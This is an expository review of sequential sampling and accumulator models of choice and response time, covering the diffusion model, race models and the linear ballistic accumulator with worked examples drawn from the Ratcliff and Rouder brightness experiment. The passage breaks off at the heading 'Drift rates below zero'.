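# Sequential Sampling and Accumulator Models of Choice and Response Time

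## What does a model of choice and response time have to explain?

Sequential sampling models are mathematical models of how a decision unfolds in time. In each model, a person or animal gathers information about the options piece by piece, keeps a running total, and responds once the total reaches a set amount. Psychologists began building these models around 1960, first for quick judgements about sights, sounds and remembered words, and later extended them to choices between gambles or goods. A sequential sampling model has to predict both which option a person chooses and how long the choice takes, using one mechanism and one set of parameters, whereas many theories of choice deal only with which option is chosen.

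### Two-choice tasks and what they measure

Most of the evidence comes from two-choice tasks, in which a person presses one of two keys to indicate, for example, whether a string of letters is a word or whether dots are drifting left or right. These tasks are deliberately simple so that one participant can make thousands of decisions in a single session (Forstmann, Ratcliff and Wagenmakers, 2016, *Sequential Sampling Models in Cognitive Neuroscience*). Each trial yields two measurements, the response and the response time (RT), which is the time from the appearance of the options to the key press.

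An experiment in Ratcliff and Rouder's (1998) *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* has become a standard test for these models. Three students judged whether patches of pixels were bright or dark, each making 8,160 judgements over ten sessions. In each patch, 3,072 pixels were grey and the other 1,024 were black or white, and the proportion of white among those 1,024 took one of 33 equally spaced values from 0 to 1. A computer drew each patch from one of two sources, the first darker on average than the second, and the student had to name the source. The sources overlapped, so a half-white patch could come from either, and nobody could be right every time. In analyses of these data, a response therefore counts as correct if it names the more likely source for that level of brightness.

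The instructions alternated between emphasizing speed and emphasizing accuracy every 204 trials. In the speed blocks, the students saw a "too slow" message after any response that took longer than 550 ms. In the accuracy blocks, they saw a "bad error" message after a wrong answer to a very bright or very dark patch.

When a person responds many times to a single kind of stimulus, hardly any responses come in the first fifth of a second. The count then rises sharply, peaks, and falls away slowly in a long right tail. The mean lies to the right of the peak, so it describes rather few actual responses. Difficulty stretches the tail more than it moves the leading edge. Singmann (2026), in *Reanalysis of Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) with Diffusion Model and LBA*, found this in the accuracy blocks, where the slowest responses lengthened much more than the fastest ones as the patches approached an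 even mix of black and white. Forstmann and colleagues add from the wider literature that the mean and standard deviation of response times rise in proportion to each other, and that whatever speeds up correct responses tends to speed up errors as well.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People can answer faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Brown and Heathcote (2008) used the three students' data to test a rival model in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*. They report that the students' mean response time more than doubled under accuracy instructions, while accuracy on the stimuli they judged best rose by only about 6 percentage points.

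Singmann's response counts can be used to check the second figure. For the 24 easiest levels of brightness (the eleven darkest and the thirteen brightest), J.F. went from 90% correct in the speed blocks to 98% in the accuracy blocks, K.R. from 92% to 99%, and N.H. from 96% to 99%. Pooled over the three, the gain is again about 6 points. Ratcliff and Rouder put response times at about 400 ms in the speed blocks at every brightness, and at 500 to 900 ms in the accuracy blocks, depending on brightness. The doubling therefore occurred on the hard patches, and responses to the easy ones slowed much less.

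This is why neither accuracy nor mean response time is very informative by itself. Suppose one person averages 450 ms and gets 90% right, and another averages 550 ms and gets 96% right. The second may see better, the two may see equally well and the second may be more careful, or the first may see better but be in a hurry. The second may also be slower to move a finger, in which case part of the difference in time has nothing to do with deciding. J.F. had the same eyes and saw the same patches in the speed blocks and the accuracy blocks. Yet if the two kinds of block had come from different people, one person would have ranked higher on accuracy and the other on speed.

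Errors and correct responses differ in speed, and this difference has proved the hardest feature of the data to model. In Brown and Heathcote's summary, errors were slower than correct responses under accuracy instructions and faster under speed instructions. In the speed blocks, J.F. saw the easiest patches 44 times and classified 40 of them correctly (91%). The correct responses took 331 ms on average and the errors 265 ms. Four errors are too few for a reliable mean, but Singmann also finds fast errors in the speed blocks across the outer levels of brightness. K.R. shows the opposite pattern most clearly. In the accuracy blocks, on patches of medium difficulty, K.R.'s correct responses took 750 to 850 ms and the errors 900 to 1,000 ms.

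Ratcliff and Rouder also report that, even in the accuracy blocks, errors on the most extreme patches were a little faster than correct responses. This finding is less certain. Singmann sees no evidence of it, and the two readings may differ because such errors were rare. In those blocks, K.R. responded "bright" on 9 of 893 trials with the eleven darkest levels, and J.F. did so on 3 of 896. The switch between slow and fast errors across the two instructions rests on much more data, and it is enough to count against a model that can produce only one kind.

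For each person, a model of this experiment has to predict the probability of each response under each of 66 combinations of brightness and instruction. For each combination, it also has to predict the full distribution of response times for correct responses and, where errors occurred, another for errors.

### Theories of choice that leave out time

The best-known theories of choice are no help here. In expected utility theory, to which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave its modern form in the 1940s, each option has a score: the utility of every possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and the products summed. The person takes the option with the highest score, and takes it every time. Two models from psychology make room for inconsistency. In Louis Thurstone's, the value of each option fluctuates from one occasion to the next and the person takes whichever is higher at the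 moment, so that the worse option sometimes wins. In Duncan Luce's, every option has a fixed strength v, and the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)).

Strengths of 3 and 1, for example, make A the choice three times in four.

These theories do not predict whether a choice takes 300 ms or 900 ms. Townsend and Busemeyer, in *Decision Making*, call them static because the preference, or the probability of choosing, does not depend on how long the person deliberates. For J.F.'s easiest patches, Luce's rule requires a ratio of strengths of about 9 to 1 in the speed blocks and about 63 to 1 in the accuracy blocks, though the patches are the same. One can use a separate pair of strengths for each instruction, but then strength is no longer a property of the patch, and the extra time J.F. took in the accuracy blocks remains unexplained.

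### Accumulation to a threshold

In sequential sampling models, a person adds up unreliable samples of information about the options. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* that random fluctuations average out if the decision can wait. When n independent samples are added, the signal grows in proportion to n but the noise grows only in proportion to √n, so four times as many samples double the signal relative to the noise. The samples can also come from information already in view. In an example from Forstmann and colleagues, a chess player sees the whole board at a glance but still has to work through the position piece by piece.

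Waiting takes time, however, so the person needs a rule for when to stop. The rule in these models is a threshold on the total. In an invented trial, a patch has slightly more white than black. Samples favouring "bright" count as positive and those favouring "dark" as negative. The total starts at 0, and the thresholds are +10 and −10. A sample arrives every 50 ms, drawn from a distribution with a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the first five samples are as follows.

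| Time (ms) | Sample | Total, starting from 0 | Total, starting from +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −6 | −6 | −3 |
| 100 | +7 | 1 | 4 |
| 150 | +3 | 4 | 7 |
| 200 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| 250 | +8 | 11 | 14 |

The first sample wrongly favors "dark", and the total drops to −6. The total then recovers, hovers for a while, and passes +10 at 250 ms, when the person decides on "bright". If seeing the patch and pressing the key together take another 250 ms, the response time is 500 ms. With the same evidence but thresholds of +5 and −5, as a person in a hurry might set, the first sample alone carries the total past −5, and the person wrongly answers "dark" after 300 ms.

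Five quantities govern such a trial. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total grows, here +2 per sample. It reflects the quality of the evidence, so it is large for a nearly white patch and close to zero for an even mix. Within-trial noise is the scatter of the samples around that average. Because of it, the same person can respond to the same patch with different answers and different response times. The threshold is the amount of accumulated evidence that triggers a response, and it reflects how cautious the person is. The starting point is the value of the total before any evidence arrives. Someone who expects bright patches might start at +3, as in the last column. The hurried decision would then have been correct, because the total would have fallen only to −3 before passing +5 at 150 ms. Non-decision time is the rest of the response time, during which the person perceives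 the patch and makes the movement.

The two imaginary people compared earlier can now differ in three separate ways. Better eyesight means a higher drift rate, greater care means a more distant threshold, and a slower finger means a longer non-decision time. The long right tail of the response-time distribution also follows from geometry that Ratcliff and Rouder draw for the diffusion model. A total that must travel 10 units needs 250 ms at 40 units per second, 333 ms at 30, 500 ms at 20 and a full second at 10. Equal reductions in speed add more and more time, so slow trials spread out much further than fast ones.

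### Three families of models

Models that share this idea differ in what accumulates. Smith and Ratcliff (2025), in *Sequential-Sampling Models of Decision Making*, classify them by their stopping rule and by whether evidence and time are discrete or continuous. The invented trial had a single total, so anything that favoured "bright" counted equally against "dark". As its 50 ms steps shrink towards zero, it becomes the diffusion model, the most widely used of the single-total models. In its simplest form, with a starting point midway between the thresholds, the diffusion model predicts that errors take exactly as long as correct responses, which was not true of the three students. Ratcliff and Rouder addressed this by letting the drift rate and the starting point vary from trial to trial.

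In the second family, the race models, each option has its own total, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*, note that a race can handle any number of options, whereas models with one relative total have historically handled two. The linear ballistic accumulator, which Brown and Heathcote fitted to the brightness data, is a race model in which the totals rise in straight lines, without noise during the trial.

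Both families grew up around quick perceptual and memory tasks. Ratcliff and Rouder apply their model mainly where responses take less than about a second, and they suspect that much slower decisions consist of several attempts, with the earlier ones ending without a confident answer. It is therefore not obvious that the same mechanism should describe someone choosing between two gambles. Decision field theory, the main representative of the third family, is an attempt to show that it does. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992), in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*, describe a person choosing between two courses of action by moving a finger to a left or a right button. A preference state begins at some initial value and shifts as the person thinks over the possible consequences of each action, until it reaches −θ (left) or +θ (right). With two options this is again one total between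 two thresholds, but the samples, which come from a patch on a screen in the brightness task, here come from the person's own attention. As attention moves from one possible consequence to another, it pushes the preference toward the action that looks better at that moment.

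## How does the diffusion model produce a choice and its time?

When the jumps in the invented brightness trial become infinitely small, two short formulas give the error rate and the average decision time. Together they explain the speed-accuracy trade-off. The same mathematics shows why the simplest version of the diffusion model gets the speed of errors wrong. Roger Ratcliff corrected that fault, and psychologists now use his version of the model.

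### From a random walk to a diffusion

Suppose each sample moves the total up or down by one unit. The patch is bright, so 55% of the samples move it up. The total follows a random walk that ends when it reaches a threshold at +10 or −10. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, simulated twenty walks with these settings and found that their lengths varied widely. A walk can finish in ten steps, but the average is about 76, and about 12% of walks end at −10, the wrong threshold.

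Suppose each step changes the total by 0.1 and takes 10 ms. Upward steps outnumber downward ones by 10 in every 100, so the total rises by 1 per second on average. Making the walk finer without changing its behaviour requires shrinking the steps in proportion to the square root of the interval between them. If the interval falls to a quarter (2.5 ms), the step size halves to 0.05. The surplus of upward steps also halves, to 5 in every 100, so 52.5% of steps go up. The average rise is still 1 per second, and the scatter after one second is unchanged. If the steps shrank as fast as the intervals, the noise would average away, and every trial with the same patch would follow the same path.

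Continued without end, this refinement leads to the equation

dx = v dt + σ dW.

Here x is the total and dx is its change during a tiny interval dt. The term v dt is the steady contribution of the drift rate v, which is positive for a bright patch and negative for a dark one. The term σ dW is the within-trial noise, where dW is drawn afresh at every instant from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance dt. Without thresholds, the total after t seconds would have a mean of vt and a standard deviation of σ√t. The decision ends when x first reaches +θ or −θ. Ratcliff and Rouder put the lower threshold at 0 and the upper one at a, the boundary separation, which is the same model with the scale moved up by θ.

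### The error rate and the mean decision time

For a total that starts midway between the thresholds, with a positive drift rate so that +θ is the correct response,

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2vθ/σ²)),

mean decision time = (θ/v) · tanh(vθ/σ²).

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. Moehlis, Brown and colleagues (2004) derive both formulas from the diffusion equation in *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*, but the random walk is enough to show why they hold.

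Every path that ends at +10 has a mirror image that ends at −10 after the same number of steps. The original has ten more upward steps than downward ones, and the mirror image has ten more downward than upward, so the original is more probable by a factor of (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4. This factor is the same for every such pair, however long the path. Correct decisions therefore outnumber errors by about 7.4 to 1, and errors make up 11.9% of decisions. As the steps shrink, the factor approaches exp(2vθ/σ²).

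The second formula comes from computing the total's average end point in two ways. The total rises by v per second on average, so its average end point is v times the mean decision time. Because the total always ends at +θ or −θ, its average end point is also θ times the difference between the proportions of correct responses and errors. With v = σ = θ = 1, these proportions are 0.881 and 0.119, so the average end point is 0.76 and the mean decision time is 0.76 seconds.

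| Drift rate v | Threshold θ | Errors | Mean decision time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

The noise σ is 1 throughout. Multiplying v, θ and σ by the same number leaves the predicted choices and response times unchanged, because they depend only on ratios of the parameters (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*). Modellers therefore fix one parameter, usually σ, and express the others relative to it.

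The first three rows of the table show the speed-accuracy trade-off for the same patch and eyesight at different thresholds. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts errors from 11.9% to 1.8% and makes the average decision two and a half times as long. Raising it to 3 would add more than a second and remove only about 1.5 percentage points of error, so the gain in accuracy shrinks quickly as the threshold rises.

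A higher drift rate makes choices both faster and more accurate. With the threshold at 1, doubling the drift rate also brings errors down to 1.8%, but the mean decision time falls to 0.48 seconds. The error rate depends on drift rate and threshold only through their product, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a person is careful (a high threshold) or sharp-eyed (a high drift rate). The mean decision time also depends on the ratio of the two parameters, so accuracy and time together can separate them. A shortcut called the EZ method inverts formulas of this kind to estimate the parameters from data.

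The second formula also explains why accuracy instructions in the brightness experiment slowed the students far more on hard patches than on easy ones. As the drift rate approaches zero, the mean decision time approaches θ²/σ². Noise alone then moves the total to a threshold, and doubling the distance θ quadruples the time. With a strong drift, the time is close to θ/v, so doubling the distance doubles the time.

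With σ fixed at 0.1, Ratcliff and Rouder estimated K.R.'s boundary separation at 0.073 in the speed blocks and 0.186 in the accuracy blocks, with drift rates up to about 0.45. On a patch with no drift, these boundary separations give mean decision times of 133 ms and 865 ms. At the strongest drift, they give 75 ms and 207 ms. Greater caution therefore adds about 730 ms to K.R.'s mean decision time on the hardest patches and 130 ms on the easiest. The calculation leaves out variation between trials, which would shorten the longest of these times somewhat.

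### The shape of the time distribution

The model predicts a distribution of decision times as well as their mean. No path can reach a threshold at once, because noise needs time to build up, so the distribution starts near zero and rises steeply. Later, the totals that are still undecided settle into a fixed distribution between the thresholds, and from then on the same fraction of those remaining finishes in each moment. With v = σ = θ = 1, this fraction is about 16% in every tenth of a second, and with θ = 2 it is about 8%. This produces a long, thinning tail. Noise within trials produces this skew even if every trial has the same drift rate.

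Ratcliff and McKoon describe how the parameters affect the shape of the response time distribution by comparing the time by which the fastest 10% of responses have occurred with the time by which 90% have. When the drift rate falls, the later time typically increases about four times as much as the earlier one. When the thresholds move apart, the later time increases only about twice as much, so greater caution noticeably delays even the quickest responses. Adding the non-decision time shifts the whole distribution to the right.

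An experiment tested the prediction about drift rate by having fifteen students judge whether a field of dots was drifting left or right. Between 5% and 50% of the dots moved together, and the rest moved at random. From the hardest displays to the easiest, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and mean response time fell from about 660 to 550 ms. The slow end of the response time distribution moved by as much as 300 ms, and the fast end by less than 40 ms. A change in drift rate with fixed thresholds should produce this pattern.

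The model also predicts right-skewed response times, so symmetrical distributions would count against it. Ratcliff and McKoon report that in one set of data from monkeys performing the dots task, the distributions were almost symmetrical, and the standard model does not fit them. Their students' distributions had the usual right tail, so the discrepancy may lie in how the monkeys did the task, though the model does not explain why the monkeys differed.

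### A head start for one response

Moehlis and colleagues also give versions of both formulas for a total that starts above zero, as it might for a person who expects mostly bright patches. With v = σ = θ = 1 and a starting point of +0.5, the total has half as far to go to "bright" and one and a half times as far to go to "dark". Shown a bright patch, the person answers "bright" 97% of the time instead of 88%, taking 0.42 seconds on average instead of 0.76. Shown a dark patch, the person wrongly answers "bright" 36% of the time instead of 12%, again taking 0.42 seconds on average. "Dark" responses become rarer and slower, averaging 0.99 seconds for either patch.

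Bias can also enter through the drift rate. The person might treat a slightly dark patch as evidence for "bright", which adds a constant to the drift rate of every patch. Both kinds of bias make one response more frequent and faster, but a shifted starting point changes the fast end of the response time distribution a great deal, while a shifted drift rate mainly changes the slow end. According to *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016), the starting point moves when one stimulus becomes more frequent, while paying people more for one correct response produces a mixture of the two biases.

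### Why the simple model fails on errors

Every path to the correct threshold is 7.4 times as probable as its mirror image, whether it has 12 steps or 200, so errors contain the same proportions of short and long paths as correct responses. With its starting point midway between the thresholds, the model therefore predicts the same distribution of response times for errors and correct responses. The data contradict this prediction. Ratcliff and colleagues write that such equality "is never observed empirically".

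With a constant bias, correct and incorrect "bright" responses still take equally long, and so do correct and incorrect "dark" ones. In the example above, "bright" takes 0.42 seconds whether the patch is bright or dark. Changing the threshold or the drift rate does not create a difference either, because the mirror-image argument holds for any value of them.

### Variation from trial to trial

Ratcliff's repair keeps the diffusion process but lets its parameters vary from trial to trial. In the full model, the drift rate comes from a normal distribution around the average for that stimulus, with standard deviation η (eta), and the starting point comes from a uniform distribution around its own average. Both are fixed within a trial, so the mirror-image argument still applies to trials with the same drift rate and starting point, but not to the mixture of all trials.

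Ratcliff and Rouder illustrate variable drift with two values. On half the trials the drift is strong, the person is right 95% of the time, and both correct responses and errors take 400 ms. On the other half the drift is weak, the person is right 80% of the time, and both take 600 ms. Four out of five errors come from the weak trials, while slightly more than half of correct responses come from the strong trials, so errors are slower on average.

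The starting point can also vary across trials. Let v = σ = θ = 1, and let the total start at +0.5 on half the trials and at −0.5 on the other half. Errors are frequent and fast on trials that start near the wrong threshold. Trials that start near the correct threshold produce very few errors, which are slow.

| Kind of trial | Correct | Mean time when correct | Mean time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
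| Strong drift | 95% | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Weak drift | 80% | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Both drifts mixed | 87.5% | 491 ms | 560 ms |
| Start near the correct threshold | 96.8% | 417 ms | 993 ms |
| Start near the wrong threshold | 64.4% | 993 ms | 417 ms |
| Both starts mixed | 80.6% | 647 ms | 465 ms |

The times in the upper half of the table are whole response times, and those in the lower half are decision times.

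When both drift rate and starting point vary across trials, a change of threshold can turn slow errors into fast ones. Ratcliff and McKoon show this with σ = 0.1 and a starting point that varies over a range of 0.07. When the thresholds are 0.16 apart, as they might be under accuracy instructions, the starting point is never close to either one, so the variation in drift rate dominates and errors are slow. When they are 0.08 apart, some trials start very close to the wrong threshold, and errors are fast. The same change in caution that explains the speed of the students in the brightness experiment is therefore enough to explain why their errors were slow under accuracy instructions and fast under speed instructions.

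Variable drift helps to fit error times, and it also has support from experiments in which a signal tells the person to answer at once, after a delay that the experimenter varies. If the drift rate were the same on every trial, accuracy would climb towards 100% as the delay grew, because the drift would eventually outweigh any amount of noise. In practice accuracy levels off below 100%. Variable drift explains this ceiling, since on some trials the drift points towards the wrong answer and more time makes an error more likely. If the average drift rate equals η, for instance, the ceiling is 84%.

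Ratcliff and colleagues also cite brain recordings as evidence that drift rate varies between trials. In one study, people judged whether pictures showed faces or cars, and researchers used the brain's electrical activity to sort the trials into more face-like and more car-like ones. The diffusion model, fitted separately to the two groups, gave clearly different drift rates. Ratcliff and colleagues note that signal detection theory, the standard account of detecting faint stimuli, has long allowed signal strength to vary between presentations, and that hardly anyone objects to it there. Some researchers still prefer to explain slow errors with thresholds that fall over time.

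A third source of variation, in non-decision time, was added to the model later and has a smaller effect. If non-decision time varies uniformly over a range of 100 ms, its standard deviation is about 29 ms. Ratcliff and McKoon show that combining it with a decision time whose standard deviation is 100 ms raises the total to only 104 ms, because the variances of independent sources add. Variation in non-decision time matters mainly for the fastest responses, which in some data vary more across conditions than the model would otherwise allow.

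### What the repair costs

For one type of stimulus and an unbiased person, the simple model has three free parameters: drift rate, boundary separation and non-decision time. The full model has seven, adding the starting point and three measures of variability. Each further level of difficulty adds one drift rate, so the full model has ten parameters for an experiment with four levels. The simple model has simple formulas for error rate and mean decision time. Bogacz and colleagues note that in the full model these involve integrals with no exact solution, so a computer has to approximate them.

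The model has few free parameters compared with the data it fits. In the brightness experiment, Ratcliff and Rouder found that the drift rate followed a straight line when plotted against the probability that a patch came from the brighter source, so two parameters could replace 33 separate drift rates. They counted six free parameters for each student across the speed and accuracy blocks, to fit hundreds of independent data points. This count excludes the variability of the starting point, which they fixed at a tenth of the distance to the threshold instead of estimating.

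The full diffusion model is still flexible enough that Ratcliff and colleagues say they have seen few, if any, patterns of fast and slow errors it cannot fit, which a sceptic can read as a weakness. They answer the charge that it could fit anything by noting that it must still predict right-skewed response time distributions. This dispute has its own literature. Their reply is fair with regard to the shape of the distributions, but the relative speed of errors alone is no longer much of a test of the model.

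### From Stone to the present

The model developed over about forty years. In 1960 Mervyn Stone applied the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure from the Second World War for deciding when to stop collecting data, to how long people take to choose. Donald Laming developed the idea into a random walk model of choice in 1968. He also let the starting point vary, reasoning that people may begin sampling before the stimulus appears, and this allowed the model to produce the fast errors he found in his experiments.

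Ratcliff replaced the random walk with a continuous diffusion in 1978, in a theory of how people recognize words they have studied. A word such as "dog" may be better remembered on one trial than on another, so he let the drift rate vary across trials, which made errors slower than correct responses. In 1981 he suggested that varying both the drift rate and the starting point might account for every pattern of fast and slow errors. Testing this meant searching many combinations of parameter values, and Ratcliff and Rouder say they lacked the computing power to do so until the late 1990s. The model gained variable non-decision time in 2002.

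*Overview*, the opening chapter of Smith and Ratcliff's *Diffusion Process Models of Decision Making* (2025), traces this line of work further back, through Thurstone's theory of comparison to Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century work on the smallest differences people can notice. It presents diffusion models as a unified account of accuracy and response time. The book treats the model with constant drift and fixed thresholds as the standard case. Later chapters allow thresholds that change over time, stimulus information that builds up gradually, or answers on a continuous scale. The book covers rapid decisions that people make hundreds of times a day, such as recognizing a face or reacting to traffic.

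## How do race models work, and can accumulation do without noise?

The diffusion model's single evidence total can be seen as a race between two linked totals. Heathcote and Matzke (2022), in *Winner Takes All!*, compare it to a tug of war, in which every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. In the other race models, each response has its own total.

### Counting towards a criterion

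The early race models were counting models. In David LaBerge's recruitment model of 1962, a person picks up one unit of evidence at regular intervals. Each unit belongs to one response, and the person responds when either count reaches a criterion. If the criterion is three and the units come in the order bright, dark, dark, bright, bright, the person answers "bright" after the fifth unit. In the counter model associated with A. R. Pike, the units arrive at random times. In Douglas Vickers's accumulator model of 1970, the units can differ in size. The person compares each sample with a reference level and adds any excess to the "bright" total or any shortfall to the "dark" total, so a very bright sample counts for more than a faintly bright one.

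Vickers also used the two totals to explain confidence. When one total reaches its threshold, the gap between the two can be small or large, and its size is a natural measure of how sure the person should be. The diffusion model has no such measure, because its single total always ends at the same distance from the other threshold.

These models predicted the wrong shape for the response-time distribution. The time to collect n units is the sum of n waiting times, and sums of many independent quantities approach the normal distribution, which is symmetrical. For a counter whose units arrive at random moments, the skewness of the finishing time is 2/√n, which is 1 for four units and 0.4 for twenty-five. The models therefore predict that response times become more symmetrical as people grow more careful and so collect more units. Heathcote and Love (2012), in *Linear Deterministic Accumulator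 Models of Simple Choice*, point out that real distributions keep a strong right skew in all but the simplest and fastest decisions. The early race models also failed to produce the very fast errors that people sometimes make.

### What the ballistic models leave out

In 2001 Marius Usher and James McClelland avoided the problem of symmetry with the leaky competing accumulator, a race model in which each total gradually decays and also inhibits the others. Besides this leakage and competition, their model had noise within each trial and variation between trials in starting points and drift rates.

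Brown and Heathcote (2005), in *A ballistic model of choice response time*, removed the noise within trials but kept leakage and competition between accumulators. Their 2008 model, the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), drops those too, so each accumulator's total rises in a straight line, independently of the others. In the LBA, only variation between trials can explain why the same person answers the same question differently on two occasions.

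Heathcote and Love explain that "ballistic" means only that evidence accumulates without random fluctuation during the decision. The drift rate may still change if the stimulus switches halfway through a trial from favouring one response to favouring the other.

Earlier models had also used straight-line accumulation. In LATER, which Roger Carpenter and colleagues used to model the timing of eye movements, a single total rises to a threshold at a speed that varies from trial to trial. A related model by Reeves, Santhi and DeCaro has one total and two thresholds, so an error occurs only when the total drifts toward the wrong threshold. These errors come from the thin tail of the distribution of drift rates, and according to Brown and Heathcote, the predicted distribution of their response times has a shape never seen in real errors. When each response has its own accumulator, errors arise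 in the same way as correct responses, so their response time distributions can have similar shapes, as they do in data.

### The linear ballistic accumulator

On each trial an accumulator starts at a value k, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and A. It rises at a speed d, which comes from a normal distribution with mean v and standard deviation s. The threshold b is at least as high as A. Every accumulator gets its own k and d on every trial, independently of the others, and the mean v is higher for the response that fits the stimulus. Since nothing changes on the way up, the finishing time is distance divided by speed:

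(b − k) / d.

The response time is the shortest finishing time plus a constant non-decision time.

The next table shows three invented trials with A = 0.5. In each pair of numbers, the accumulator for the correct response comes first. Times are in seconds.

| Trial | Speeds d | Starts k | Finishing times, b = 1 | Response | Finishing times, b = 1.5 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 and 1.2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.45 and 0.67 | correct | 0.70 and 1.08 | correct |
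| 2 | 2.0 and 1.2 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.45 and 0.42 | error | 0.70 and 0.83 | correct |
| 3 | 1.0 and 1.25 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.90 and 0.64 | error | 1.40 and 1.04 | error |

With b = 1, the error on the second trial is fast because the wrong accumulator starts at the top of its range and reaches the threshold before the faster one can overtake it. On the third trial, the evidence is misleading because the wrong accumulator happens to draw the higher speed, and the error is slow because both speeds are low. Raising the threshold to 1.5 gives the correct accumulator time to overtake on the second trial but does not prevent the error on the third.

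This is how the LBA reproduces the switch in the brightness experiment. Under speed instructions, the threshold is close to A, so many errors occur because the wrong accumulator happens to start near the threshold, and errors are fast. Under accuracy instructions, the threshold is well above A, so these head starts no longer matter, and the remaining errors come from slow trials on which the wrong accumulator has the higher speed. As in the diffusion model, variable drift also sets a ceiling on accuracy. If the mean drift rates are 2.0 and 1.2 and s is 0.5, the wrong accumulator has the higher speed on about 13% of trials.

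The model needs a formula for the finishing time of one accumulator. By time t the accumulator has climbed td, which varies normally across trials with mean tv and standard deviation ts. It has finished if this climb exceeds b − k, the distance to the threshold, which is uniform between b − A and b. Averaging over the possible distances gives the probability that it has finished by time t,

F(t) = 1 − (ts/A) · [G(z₂) − G(z₁)],

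where z₁ = (b − A − tv)/(ts), z₂ = (b − tv)/(ts) and G(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z). Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Differentiating F gives the density of the finishing time,

f(t) = (1/A) · [v(Φ(z₂) − Φ(z₁)) + s(φ(z₁) − φ(z₂))].

Response i occurs at time t if accumulator i finishes at that moment and none of the others has finished yet. Because the accumulators are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the density of response i at time t is

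f_i(t) · ∏ (1 − F_j(t)),

with the product running over all the other accumulators j. This is the defective distribution of response i, and the area under it is the probability of choosing i.

With mean drift rates of 2.0 and 1.2 again, b = 1 and A = s = 0.5, the correct accumulator has finished on 80% of trials after half a second and the wrong one on 30%. Their finishing-time densities at that moment are 1.56 and 1.70. Multiplying each density by the probability that the other accumulator has not finished gives 1.56 × 0.70 = 1.09 for a correct response and 1.70 × 0.195 = 0.33 for an error, so about 77% of the responses made at this moment are correct. A third option with the same mean drift rate as the wrong one multiplies both results by another 0.70, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. With ten options, the density of each response is a product of ten factors.

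### Fits to two, four and ten options

Brown and Heathcote first tried the model on three experiments in which people decided whether a string of letters was a word. The strings included common words such as CHAIR, rarer ones such as CINCH, and invented ones such as CLARP. Only the drift rate could differ between kinds of string. For three kinds, the LBA needed seven parameters: three drift rates, plus A, b, s and the non-decision time. Ratcliff and two colleagues had used six parameters beyond the drift rates for the same data, and the LBA fitted at least as well. Its largest misses, of up to 90 ms, were for the slowest tenth of the errors, which made up less than 1% of the responses to any kind of string. The LBA needs fewer parameters partly because the two mean drift rates are set to add up to 1, so a better match to "word" means a worse match to "non-word". With several kinds of string,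 this assumption affects which errors the model predicts, and other conventions would predict different ones.

On the brightness data the LBA had as many free parameters as the diffusion model, and it reproduced the change from slow errors to fast ones in all three students. Drift rates stayed the same across the two instructions. For J.F. the estimates of A and b were both 181 in the speed blocks, and 527 and 673 in the accuracy blocks. The average distance from starting point to threshold was therefore about 90 units under speed instructions and about 410 under accuracy instructions. But these estimates also imply that J.F.'s starting points were nearly three times as variable under accuracy instructions, and it is hard to see why being careful would have that effect. A version in which A kept a fixed proportion to b fitted slightly worse.

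The ten-option test used data from a single person who saw one of ten lines on each of about 7,500 trials and had to name its length from 1 to 10. Ten lines and ten responses could call for 100 drift rates, but Brown and Heathcote used only eleven parameters. Ten were the drift rates for the correct response to each line, and the other was a ratio that set the drift rate of every wrong response at 0.225 times that of the correct one. The model captured the faster and more accurate responses to the shortest and longest lines, and the shift of about 0.2 seconds in the fastest responses across the range. It overestimated accuracy on lines 1 and 10. Because of the single ratio, it also predicts that the person is as likely to call line 5 "10" as "6", so this version describes how quickly people name a line and how often they are right, but not which mistakes they make.

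More options create a further difficulty. Adding accumulators shortens the time until the first one finishes, whereas people slow down in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, a regularity known as Hick's law. In the worked example, the decision is still open after half a second on about 14% of trials with two accumulators, but on fewer than 10% with three. The LBA can match Hick's law if the threshold rises with the number of options, but nothing in the model requires it to. Heathcote and Matzke describe a later variant, the advantage LBA, in which each accumulator gathers evidence for one option over one rival. A response occurs only when all of its accumulators have finished, and more rivals mean more accumulators that must finish, so Hick's law follows.

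Because the LBA handles several responses with a simple formula, it can also serve as the last stage of a larger model. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) connects it to a neural network that converts the image on the screen into four mean drift rates. Jaffe and colleagues fitted the network and the LBA together, separately for each of 75 practised players of an online game. The player presses an arrow key to show which way the central bird in a flock is pointing, while the birds around it may point elsewhere. The models' mean response times correlated at 0.99 with the players', and, like the players, the models were slower and less accurate when the surrounding birds pointed the wrong way. On such trials, however, the players were least accurate when they were fastest, and the models showed the opposite pattern. Jaffe and colleagues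 suspect that this is because the LBA's drift rate is fixed during a trial, whereas people may take a moment to filter out the surrounding birds.

### Drift rates below zero

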